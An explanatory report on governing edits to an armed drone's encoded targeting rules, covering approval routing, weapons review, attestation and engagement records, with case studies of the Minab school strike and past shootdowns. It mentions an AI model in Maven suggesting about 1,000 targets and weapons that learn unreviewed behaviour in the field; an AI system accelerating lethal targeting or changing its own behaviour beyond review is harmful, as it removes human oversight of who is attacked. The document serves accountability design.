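### Consent, acknowledgement and report

A headquarters may need these people's consent or acknowledgement, or may only have to send them a report. A person whose consent is needed can refuse the change, and the drone rejects the file without that person's signature. A person who only has to acknowledge the change cannot veto it, but the drone does not apply it until he or she confirms having read and understood it. A report is due by a deadline after the change and does not delay it.

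Confusing notification with consent misrepresents who approved a change. If a headquarters treats an operator's acknowledgement as consent, the operator appears to share responsibility for a general's decision. If it treats a legal adviser's silence after a report as consent, the record will show a legal clearance that nobody gave.

Software can enforce the waiting period. The drone stores version 42 next to version 41 and switches only when the ground station sends a signed activation message, which the station can't create until it has all the required acknowledgements. In the meantime the drone could permit only those attacks that both versions permit:

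*P*₄₁ ∧ *P*₄₂

When the new version loosens a limit, this formula reduces to the old rule, so a truck 400 metres from the clinic stays off limits. When the new version tightens a limit, the formula reduces to the new rule, which applies at once. Nobody has to correctly label the edit as loosening or tightening first.

It also works for a new recognition model. In the earlier example, the old and new models each accepted 1,000 test images, including 60 that the other rejected, so a drone that required both to agree would accept 940. It would reject the five farm lorries that the new model mistook for launchers, but also 55 real launchers. A drone without the computing power to run both models would have to keep using the old one. If the update is needed because the old model mistakes ambulances for trucks, the unit should instead stop attacks on trucks until the new model is ready.

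Every required acknowledgement adds a possible delay. If ten people must acknowledge a change and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing so within an hour, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Giving each of them an equally reliable deputy who can answer instead raises it to about 97.5 per cent. Keeping the list short and naming deputies therefore makes delay less likely. A click on "received" is weak evidence of understanding, so recipients could answer the same kind of test question as approvers.

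### Routing five changes to the drone file

The table shows one way to apply these duties to the patrol drone. An armed force would substitute its own ranks and offices.

| Change | Consent before | Acknowledgement | Report afterwards | State until acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a limit (500 m to 700 m) | One officer with authority over the drones | Operators and the patrols they protect | Legal adviser, issuing authority, allies | Active at once |
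| Loosen a limit (500 m to 300 m) | Issuing authority, legal adviser, second reviewer | Operators, commander, allies in the sector | Weapons reviewers; ministers where they have asked for it | Inactive |
| Remove a protected site | Legal adviser and the keeper of the site list | Operators, commander, any ally that runs the site | Issuing authority | Inactive; the site stays protected |
| Update the recognition model | Weapons reviewers and commander | Operators and legal adviser | Issuing authority, allies with the same model | Inactive; both models must agree |
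| Loosen a limit in an emergency | Two duty officers, within a range approved in advance | Operators supporting the patrol | Everyone in the "loosen a limit" row, within 15 minutes | Active once the operators on shift acknowledge; lapses after four hours |

Tightening the rules is the only change here that shouldn't wait for anyone. It can still endanger people, because a patrol may walk into a street expecting cover that the drone will no longer give. If the patrol hasn't acknowledged the change within a few minutes, somebody should radio it.

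Removing a site from the protected list requires as much care as loosening a limit, so the keeper of the list should not belong to the unit that wants to attack nearby. Whoever asked for the site's protection, perhaps a medical charity, often knows best whether the building is still a clinic. The keeper can ask them during a routine check of every site, without revealing that an attack is being considered.

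For the emergency row, suppose a patrol comes under fire at 02:10 and the drone can't help because the launchers are 350 metres from the clinic. Under the American rules on who may loosen a limit, a combatant commander would generally have to approve the range beforehand, for example by allowing duty officers to go down to 300 metres when troops are under fire. Two officers sign, the operator on shift acknowledges, and the drone applies the new limit, which the file sets to expire at 06:10. The issuing authority can ratify the change, which creates a new version with its own record and expiry date. If it does nothing, the drone returns to the 500-metre limit when the change expires.

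The ground station should warn the patrol and the issuing authority half an hour before the change lapses. If the fight is still going on, the two officers could extend the change once, for an hour. Without a cap on extensions, tired headquarters staff could renew an emergency change every four hours for a month. A second emergency change to the same limit within a day should need the issuing authority's consent.

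### When a change calls for a new weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its weapons review programme is older than the treaty. Researchers know of only a handful of countries that carry out such reviews.

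The article covers "new" weapons and does not mention updates. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, reads it as also covering a weapon that is modified after passing a review. Countries that conduct reviews generally ask whether a modification changes the weapon's behaviour in a way that could matter legally.

For an artillery shell, that question concerns the shell itself. The gunners decide whom to fire at, so the reviewers can leave the law of targeting to them. The patrol drone makes part of that decision, so its reviewers have to check whether the drone can distinguish a rocket launcher from an ambulance. Retraining the model therefore changes something the reviewers examined, even if the airframe and warhead stay the same.

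A review is easier to apply to later edits if it states its limits as settings. Suppose the drone's reviewers cleared distances down to 250 metres, the small warhead, daylight, and one recognition model identified by its hash. Version 42 falls within those limits, so it needs no new review. If an edit reduces the distance to 200 metres or uses a model with a different hash, the release software can hold the file until the reviewers sign. Deleting the clinic from the list affects the attacker's separate duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, even though it doesn't make the drone a different weapon.

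There is no settled standard for how accurate the drone must be. Some countries' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty" about a target, while an international tribunal used "reasonable belief". Some lawyers want machines to do at least as well as a trained person. Unless the first review wrote down a standard, the next reviewers can't say whether a model still passes if it makes slightly more mistakes with trucks and slightly fewer with ambulances.

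Lawyers disagree most about weapons that learn in the field. On a plain reading, Article 36 would require reviewers to assess, before deployment, everything the weapon might come to do. This is probably impossible for all but tightly constrained systems, because nobody can list every situation a battlefield may present or everything the software may learn from it. Many commentators therefore favour repeated reviews after deployment, treating a weapon that has learned new behaviour as in effect a new weapon. Developers would certify the weapon for a limited set of situations, monitor it in use and send their findings to the reviewers, who could withdraw the weapon.

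That proposal has two difficulties. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle still has the same purpose and permitted targets, so calling it a new weapon after every improvement would overload the reviewers. More seriously, between reviews the weapon is used in combat with behaviour that no lawyer has examined. Reviewing changes later is acceptable if the worst thing the weapon could learn is an inefficient flight path. It is hard to defend if the weapon could learn to classify more things as trucks, because the mistake may not be noticed until the weapon kills a family. The drone's designers could allow the first kind of learning and lock everything that affects target recognition.

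Learning can also change a drone's model without anyone being told, because no routing table applies unless someone edits a file. If a unit allows learning, the drone itself has to report each new state of its model, and any change in what the drone recognises has to be routed according to the "recognition model" row.

### What the United States must tell Congress

The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The fiscal year 2025 version of this annual defence policy law also requires periodic reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

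Neither duty would require anyone to tell Congress about version 42. The first covers the policy for all autonomous weapons, and the second covers which weapons the department approves and where it sends them. If Congress already knows about a drone and the directive hasn't changed, the drone's 500-metre limit can be cut to 300 or to 30 without triggering the 30-day notice.

The periodic report to Congress could include a few totals, since sending every edit would not be useful. A classified annex might read: "Eleven limits were loosened this quarter, three of them in emergencies. The issuing authority ratified two of those three and let the other lapse." A committee could use these totals to see whether emergency changes were becoming routine, and could ask for the underlying records.

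### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The cause was a failure of target data. The people choosing targets did not know that the building was a school, although someone in American intelligence did. That gap in knowledge makes the case relevant here, although no published account describes an edit to encoded rules. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to a target that people have chosen.

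The most detailed public account of the day comes from AP (2026). It was Saturday, a school day in Iran. When news arrived that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at around 9:40, staff started calling parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools would close. The provincial governor, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the missiles struck at about 10:45. Several munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed. One father had collected his 10-year-old son ten minutes before the strike and had offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father.

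The number of dead is still in dispute. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian officials put it above 175, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force, in a building that had once been part of it. Satellite pictures showed a single site in 2013, a fence and a separate school entrance in 2016, and people apparently playing in the yard in December 2025, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of CNN reporting.

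An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. A US official separately confirmed to AP that one analyst had identified the school about seven years earlier and that the information had not reached enough of the intelligence and military staffs. When the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the target to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, its coding still marked the building as military, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

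Old technology is part of the explanation. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. The Pentagon also keeps lists of protected places such as schools and hospitals, but Wes Bryant, who worked in its office for protecting civilians, told AP that colleagues knew the lists were out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office sharply, and Bryant said its work updating the lists stopped.

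Commanders did receive a more general warning. Yuan reports that both databases indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency", and CNN followed up the story in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The war was about to start, and the Pentagon was pressing for targets. Analysts first updated mobile targets such as missile launchers, which posed the most immediate danger to American forces, and left others with data up to ten years old. An optional check of the intelligence behind each target exists, but The Decoder could not establish whether Central Command used it.

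The role of AI is less clear. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recounts that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software. The Decoder adds that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. O'Connor notes media reports that blame both over-reliance on AI and old intelligence. But the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who missed public information online and changes in the satellite pictures. AI did not create the wrong label, which was in the database long before the war, but it may have made the label more dangerous by leaving people less time to question each target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that if AI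 simply copies existing military tasks, it can speed up errors from unchallenged assumptions.

An append-only log of the target database would not have helped much here. It would have correctly shown that nobody had tampered with the building's entry, but the fault was that nobody updated the entry after the change in the town. A routing table triggered only by file edits would also have missed the change.

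Two additions would cover this gap. An analyst who doubts an entry could report the doubt to the keeper of the target list, who would have to accept or reject it in writing by a set date. The target would be suspended in the meantime. Each entry could also carry the date of its last check and stop authorising attacks when that date is too old. Senator Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth in July what formal procedures existed for analysts to report such concerns and for someone to review the target afterwards. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to meet the legal duty to take all feasible precautions.

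Reporting after the strike also went badly. Within a week, two initial assessments indicated that the United States was responsible, CNN reported. A third, deeper assessment, almost always standard after a notable strike, had not begun by early July. An official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced it, but another source said that both could have run at once. The investigators delivered their findings to Central Command in April. Only a handful of officers could read what the people involved had told the investigators, although other commanders were still launching strikes and could have learned from it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites one of CNN's sources on a possible motive for the delay. In 2025 a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's account of an earlier attack on Iran, and the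 agency's director later lost his job. The source said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat.

Congress has had no more success. In July more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account within a week and a plan to prevent another such strike. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon intended to wait until after the elections of 3 November to release its report. According to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026), Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out when the time came. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. By contrast, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. A duty to report therefore needs a deadline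 and a recipient who can enforce it.

### Too many notices

More notices might not have saved the school. The commanders already had a warning, but it covered so many targets that they could not have learned from it which one was full of children. People who receive hundreds of alerts learn to dismiss them, even the important ones.

Suppose the drone unit's map office makes 40 corrections a day and sends each one to eight people. That is 320 notices a day, most about a renamed road or a moved fence. If change-impact analysis shows that only two corrections alter what the drone may attack, the unit can send 16 notices and put the other 38 corrections in a weekly list. This works only if the analysis covers the site list as well as the rule file.

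Each notice also needs one person responsible for it, because eight people who receive the same message may each assume that one of the others is dealing with it. The routing software can name the person who must act and mark the other copies "for information only".

In the most dangerous cases, the software should block an attack instead of just issuing a warning. If an entry is too old, the software could block the attack until a named officer signs an exception and gives a reason, with a copy to the legal adviser. The officer could still give "expediency" as the reason, but would have to give it for a particular building. If officers sign hundreds of exceptions a day, they are ignoring the block as they would a warning, and their headquarters needs more analysts or fewer targets.

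### The case for speed

Waiting can also kill people. If the drone stays at 500 metres while a legal adviser sleeps, the launchers keep firing on the town. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a memo of 5 November 2026 in which Hegseth made a similar argument about defences against drones. Under the memo, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such defences as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates the defences.

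Recording delays is sensible, and a routing system makes it easy because every acknowledgement is timestamped. If the ally's liaison office regularly takes 50 minutes and everyone else takes five, the headquarters can give that office a deputy instead of dropping the ally from the list. But a force that counts only delays will push its staff towards approving everything, so it should also count the changes that went through quickly and turned out to be wrong.

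Much of the waiting can happen before the need arises. The unit can write, review and load a 300-metre version, leave it inactive and collect acknowledgements. When the launchers appear, only the activation message remains to be sent. The emergency route covers cases that nobody foresaw.

Speed matters less for a building than for a launcher that may move. The building in Minab had been a school for about a decade, and it was on a list that planners drew up before the war. At half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which 13 analysts can finish in a 40-hour week. Finding 13 analysts may be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

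Hegseth's memo was a corrected version of one from September. A footnote states that the new text removes references to a particular deputy general counsel, but the Pentagon did not immediately tell Vincent why. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's own legal adviser, so an official who kept using the September version would send the next review to the wrong lawyer.

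## Working out which rules a weapon was running

The repository and its log show which rules a headquarters approved. A drone acts on the files it has loaded, which may differ from the approved ones. A download can stop halfway, a unit can forget to update a drone that is in the repair shop, and a technician can load a file through the maintenance socket. A drone beyond radio range keeps the rules it took off with. An investigator therefore needs evidence from the weapon itself, recorded when it fired.

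### From an approved version to a loaded one

The release program puts the rule file, site list, map, recognition model and software into one package. It adds a manifest that lists every file with its hash and gives the version number, the drones that may load the package, and the start and expiry times. The program then signs the manifest, and because the manifest contains the hashes, this one signature protects all the files. A drone that receives the package checks the signature, hashes each file and compares the results with the manifest. If any file is missing or different, the drone rejects the whole package, so it never combines version 42's rules with version 41's site list.

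The drone needs two storage areas so that it can write the new package into the spare one and switch over only after every check succeeds. A power failure halfway through then leaves the old version intact. The drone should also reject any package with a lower version number than the installed one. Otherwise somebody could reload a version that headquarters had signed and later withdrawn. To restore the 500-metre limit, headquarters has to reissue it as version 43.

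The signature shows what headquarters sent, but not what the drone loaded. Measured start-up, which engineers usually call measured boot, fills that gap. As the drone starts, each program hashes the next file before using it and passes the hash to a security chip. The chip adds it to a hash chain like the one that links the entries of a log:

*M*ᵢ = *H*(*M*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(fileᵢ))

*M*₀ is zero, and the final value depends on every file and on the order in which the drone loaded them. Software can add to this value but cannot set it, and only a restart returns it to zero. Changing 500 to 300 in the rule file changes the final value, and loading further files cannot bring the old value back. Headquarters has the same files, so it can calculate the value for version 41 in advance.

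Measured start-up records that the drone loaded a bad file but doesn't stop it from loading one. It also requires a trustworthy first program. No earlier program measures that one, so the manufacturer has to put it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

### Attestation

Someone outside the drone still needs a reliable way to learn the value in the chip. Attestation provides this through a statement, signed by the device's hardware, of which software and configuration the device loaded. The chip holds a secret key that never leaves it and uses that key to sign the current value on request. The ground station sends a random number with each request, and the chip signs that number too, so the drone can't answer with an old statement. Many such chips also include a restart count and an internal clock reading in the signed statement.

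A drone that has lost contact cannot receive a random number, but it can use the hash of its own engagement record, the data it stores about one attack:

statement = Sign(*M*, *H*(engagement record), restart count, chip clock)

This ties the configuration to a single attack, so altering the record or attaching the statement to a different attack would produce a visible mismatch.

Attestation can fail to show which rules a drone was running. If a drone starts with version 41 and receives version 42 in flight, the program that loads the new rules must add their hash to the chip before using them. Reviewers can confirm that it does, because that program is one of the measured files. But if an intruder exploits a flaw in the running software and changes 500 to 300 in the drone's working memory, the value in the chip stays the same. A well-equipped laboratory might also extract the key from a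 captured chip, so headquarters should stop trusting the keys of missing drones.

An attestation also covers only the contents of files. Two drones with identical files will behave differently if one has a bent camera mount.

### What to store with each engagement

Designers of automated cyber defence face a similar problem, because a program that disconnects a hospital's server has to leave evidence of why. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose linking every command to the versions of the model, instructions, policy and response plan that produced it. Their log also records the alerts the program received, its confidence scores, the actions it considered, any human override and the state of its updates. For high-impact systems they recommend a one-way channel, so that the program can send evidence to the store but cannot rewrite it.

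Kang and colleagues applied the design to two imagined incidents, not to a working system. In one, a program mistakes a planned file transfer for an attack and cuts off a busy server. The evidence is complete, and it shows the auditors that the program made the mistake because nobody had told it about the transfer.

They suggest that an incident should pass the evidence check if at least 95 per cent of the required items are available, though operators may choose another figure. For a weapon, a percentage is the wrong test. A record with 19 of 20 items would pass even if the missing one was the hash of the rules. Some items have to be compulsory, and for the patrol drone these would be the minimum:

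| What to store | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the rule file, site list, map, recognition model and software | The exact configuration, including the data that the rules depend on |
| The chip's attestation | Whether the drone had really loaded those files |
| The value used for each condition: target class, distance, confidence, confirmation and time | Why the drone treated the attack as permitted |
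| The images and sensor readings behind those values, with the date of the last calibration | Whether the values were right |
| The clock reading, the time of its last correction and its likely error | When the attack happened, and how precisely anyone can know |
| What the operator's screen displayed, what the operator pressed and when | What the person knew, as opposed to what the machine had stored |
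| The number of the last message received from headquarters | Which orders had arrived |

The drone should keep the same record for targets it rejects, as the tests of new recognition models also require.

Most of this takes up little space. Five 32-byte hashes come to 160 bytes, and the total with the attestation and the values should stay under two kilobytes. But ten seconds of video at 8 megabits per second takes 10 megabytes. The drone can therefore transmit the small part before it fires and keep the video on board. If the small part includes a hash of the video, nobody can substitute different pictures later.

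### Lost links, destroyed weapons and wrong clocks

A drone without a radio link has to store its records and send them when the link returns, as the search-and-rescue drone does in Blycha and colleagues' exercise. Each entry needs a number. If the drone sends entries 118 and 120, investigators know that 119 is missing. Numbering doesn't reveal missing entries at the end of the sequence, so the drone should regularly transmit its latest number while it has a link.

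A drone that attacks by flying into its target destroys its onboard records, and an enemy can shoot down any drone on the way home. The safest course is to transmit the small record before impact. But making the drone wait for headquarters to confirm receipt before it fires would let an enemy easily disarm it by jamming the radio. A better fallback is to copy the record to another drone nearby or to the operator's handset, and to a memory unit built to survive a crash. If the weapon can't accept new rules in flight, an attestation at launch is enough to establish which configuration it carried.

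A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, which hardly matters. But a drone that takes its time from satellite signals can be wrong by minutes or hours if an enemy broadcasts false ones. The drone should therefore record both the time of day and a counter that only measures the seconds since it started. If the time of day jumps by twelve minutes while the counter advances by one second, somebody or something reset the clock at that moment.

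Messages also put limits on when an event happened. If an engagement record contains the hash of a message that headquarters sent at 13:40, the drone wrote the record after 13:40. If headquarters received the record at 16:05, the drone wrote it before then. These limits hold even if the drone's clock is unreliable.

### Two drones on one afternoon

Suppose headquarters approves version 42 at 14:00, with immediate effect. Drone A receives and loads it at 14:20. Drone B has been out of contact with headquarters since 13:40 because it is behind a ridge, along with the soldier who operates it over a short-range radio. At 15:10 the soldier confirms a target, and B destroys a truck 400 metres from the clinic. B reconnects at 16:05, transmits its engagement record and only then loads version 42.

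At 18:00 somebody enters a correction in the headquarters database, stating that both drones loaded version 42 at 13:00, while B was still in contact.

Each entry in a well-designed database has an effective time, when a rule applied or an event happened, and a record time, when somebody made the entry. The person making a correction may choose the effective time, but the server sets the record time. A correction adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place.

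| Record time | Entry | Effective time |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Headquarters approves version 42 | 14:00 |
| 14:20 | Drone A attests to version 42 | 14:20 |
| 16:05 | Drone B hands over its engagement record, with an attestation to version 41 | 15:10 |
| 16:05 | Drone B attests to version 42 | 16:05 |
| 18:00 | Correction: both drones loaded version 42 | 13:00 |

Storing both the effective time and the recording time of each entry lets an investigator see what the database showed at any earlier moment. At 17:00 it showed that B was running version 41 when it fired. At 18:01 it contained an entry showing that B had version 42 on board when it fired. If the database had kept only effective times and let corrections overwrite earlier entries, it would show version 42 with no sign that it had ever shown version 41.

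The record time shows that the correction came almost three hours after the strike. That is suspicious but doesn't make it false, since a busy clerk may enter a true fact late. The attestation settles the matter, in four steps:

1. The value that B's chip signed matches the files of version 41 and doesn't match those of version 42.
2. The signed statement contains the hash of the engagement record, so it belongs to this strike and not to an earlier flight.
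3. The headquarters log received the record and the statement at 16:05, nearly two hours before the correction, and the log's witnesses can confirm the order.
4. Version 42 had no approval signature before 14:00, when B was already out of reach, so B would have rejected the package at 13:00.

B's record puts the strike at 15:22. When B reconnected at 16:05, its clock showed 16:17, so it was 12 minutes fast, and the counter shows no jump during the flight. Subtracting 12 minutes puts the strike at 15:10. The attestation would prove which version B was running even without this correction, but the time matters for determining whether headquarters had approved the shorter distance by the time B fired.

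Without the attestation and the record times, an investigator would probably conclude, wrongly, that the drone worked correctly, because version 42 permits attacks 300 metres from a protected site, B had version 42, and the truck was 400 metres away. An investigator who noticed only that the loading time came before the approval might wrongly accuse a technician of installing an unapproved rule.

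B attacked even though the rule it was running forbade it. According to the engagement record, B attacked because it had calculated a distance of 510 metres, having misjudged the truck's position by 110 metres. The strike fell within the commander's new order only by luck. If the investigator closes the case, the same fault may remain in every other drone. Under version 42, that fault would let a drone attack a target 190 metres from a clinic while calculating the distance as 300.

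### Rebuilding the configuration and replaying the event

To confirm this, investigators can run version 41 again. They should use the released package if anyone kept it. Otherwise they can rebuild it from the files in the repository, but that means compiling them again, and compilers often insert the date or a folder name, so the new copy may have a different hash from the original. If the hashes of the package produce the value that B's chip signed, the investigators have the right configuration. They may also need the same model of processor, which means keeping a few old ones.

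The rule itself is the easiest part to replay. The investigators put B's logged values into the five conditions, and anyone can check by hand that 510 is at least 500. They can also rerun the recognition model on the stored images to see whether it gives the logged confidence, say 0.93. Then they can change one input at a time. With the truck's true position, the distance becomes 400 metres and version 41 blocks the attack, so the position error was enough to change the decision.

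Replaying the whole flight is much harder, and the result can differ from what happened. The drone may have stored compressed images when the model had used the full ones. It may have followed the truck for ten minutes but stored only the last ten seconds, even though its identification depended on earlier images. Programs that run at the same time may finish in a different order. A failing chip or an overheated camera may have caused an error that a working machine will not repeat.

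Even the arithmetic can vary between runs, because computers round their results and the order of additions therefore matters. In a common number format with about seven digits of precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A recognition model adds up millions of numbers, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order each time. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the decision when the result is near a threshold. If the threshold for firing is 0.9, a drone that calculated a confidence of 0.901 would have fired, but a replay that calculates 0.899 would show it holding fire.

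Investigators should therefore run the replay many times and report the spread. If the replay permits the attack in 620 of 1,000 runs, the decision was close to the threshold, and no single run proves much. They should also compare the values at each stage with those in the engagement record to find where they first differ. A matching final answer is not enough to show that the replay is accurate, because two errors can cancel out.

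A person's decision is even harder to replay, because an operator who sees the scene again already knows how it ended. Investigators can reconstruct what the screen displayed if the drone's controls recorded it, but they cannot reconstruct what the operator noticed.

Real inquiries have had far less evidence than drone B's record provides. Three of them concern air-defence weapons that crews operated with a computer's help. In each, the investigators had to establish both what was in the computer's memory and what the crew believed.

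### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with some 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of his superiors.

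The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded the position, height and speed of every aircraft it tracked, second by second, along with their transponder replies and many of the buttons that operators pressed. A courier took the magnetic tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia, where staff signed for them on 6 July. The laboratory copied everything except less than 1 per cent of one non-critical tape. The tapes contradicted the message that the ship had sent more than nine hours after the strike:

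| | The ship's message | The tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 7,800 feet and descending | Climbing throughout; 13,500 feet when the first missile hit |
| Speed | 445 knots | 383 knots |
| Transponder | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only the code that air traffic control had assigned to the airliner |

By then the mistakes had reached the public. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described an aircraft diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet outside its usual air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts, but the airliner was inside the corridor.

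Fogarty's team could explain some of the contradictions. An operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but the device that read transponder codes stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the F-14 code. An air controller had remembered a real altitude, 7,800 feet, but assigned it to the wrong moment. The tapes showed that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling.

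The petty officer who reported that the aircraft was descending had a display that showed it climbing, so instrument error does not explain his reports. Three other crew members supported him, though Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. Without the tapes, an inquiry might well have believed the four matching accounts.

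Parts of the record were missing. The laboratory could not extract data from the large display system, so nobody could determine what the captain and his two main advisers did at their consoles. No other ship supplied tapes, although the crew of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, remembered a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. Iran held the wreckage and any flight recorders.

The public also can't learn which encoded rules the ship was running. Aegis operators can enter "doctrine", conditions under which the system labels or engages aircraft automatically. Fogarty asked the laboratory to analyse what doctrine the crew had entered and switched on, but the published report has nothing under its heading for combat systems doctrine. The censors removed most of the section on the rules of engagement too, leaving a statement that the ship carried a current copy of them.

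The tapes proved what the airliner did and what data the system had, but not why the captain fired, and the senior officers who reviewed them disagreed about that. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that report alone was unlikely to have been decisive.

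The tapes also show that the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 during its seven-minute flight, and that a few minutes later 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. Fogarty found no moment when the link between the ships gave two aircraft the same number. Even so, a record that identified a target only by a reusable number could lead an investigator to the wrong aircraft.

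### The Tornado and the Patriot battery, 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Ministry of Defence published the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

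The Board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The US Army, which ran a parallel investigation, also shared information. From this evidence, the Board could establish which criteria the Patriot's computer had used. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's flight path met these criteria as it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and listed them among the contributory factors.

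The criteria worked as their authors intended, and nobody had silently edited them. The problem was that nobody had narrowed them for this war, so a change log would have contained no suspicious entry. An inquiry needs the full text of the rules in force, including the ones that nobody has changed for years.

The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two kinds of radio identification that coalition aircraft used. It could check the encrypted kind, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted kind. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which the Board believed may have made the codes harder to obtain. The crew had about a minute to decide and could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. A drone that checked its package against the manifest would detect that the code file was missing.

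The Board had the least evidence about the Tornado's own transponder. Ground crew had successfully tested the encrypted code before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. A British missile unit regularly checked departing aircraft and had not logged a fault. A log that records only faults, however, cannot show whether the Tornado passed the check or was never checked. The Board concluded that the transponder had failed, most likely because of a loss of power that the cockpit might not have displayed. The commander who reviewed the findings recommended a positive check of every aircraft after take-off.

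US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement", as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. The British Board agreed that the crew had complied, but it listed the rules of engagement among the causes because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. Proof of which rule a weapon was running can therefore clear the crew of breaking it and also support criticism of the people who wrote it.

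### Flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 as it left Tehran. All 176 people on board died. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) attributes the shootdown to a missile launcher that its crew had moved and not realigned with north, so that every target appeared 107 degrees clockwise of its real direction.

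The numbers can be partly checked. The airliner was at 143 degrees from the launcher, but the operator saw it at 250, a difference of 107. The same error would have changed its true course of 309 degrees to 56 (309 + 107 − 360), but the operator's display reportedly showed 52. A course is harder to measure precisely than a direction from the launcher, so the four-degree gap may mean nothing. The error made an airliner climbing out of Tehran's airport, in the south-east, look like something approaching from the south-west.

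The published times are given to the second, and Iran's investigators allow an error of three seconds in each. The operator detected the target at 02:43:56 (Universal Time), tried to notify his coordination centre at 02:44:21, got no answer and fired 20 seconds later. He fired again at 02:45:11. The investigators put the last signal from the airliner at 02:44:58 and the explosion of the first missile's warhead at 02:44:59. That one-second gap is within the margin of error, so the order is uncertain, and the investigators treat the two events as simultaneous.

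Iran did not publish the evidence behind its account. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), giving the view of Canada's Transportation Safety Board in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, called the misalignment plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. Iran's final report did not explain in detail how the misalignment happened, how the crew checked the calibration, what training the operator had or why the call to the command centre failed. Iran's investigators argued that military activities were outside the scope of a civil accident investigation, and the Canadians disagreed. Canadian investigators had attended the reading of the flight recorders in Paris, but Iran did not let them listen to the cockpit recordings.

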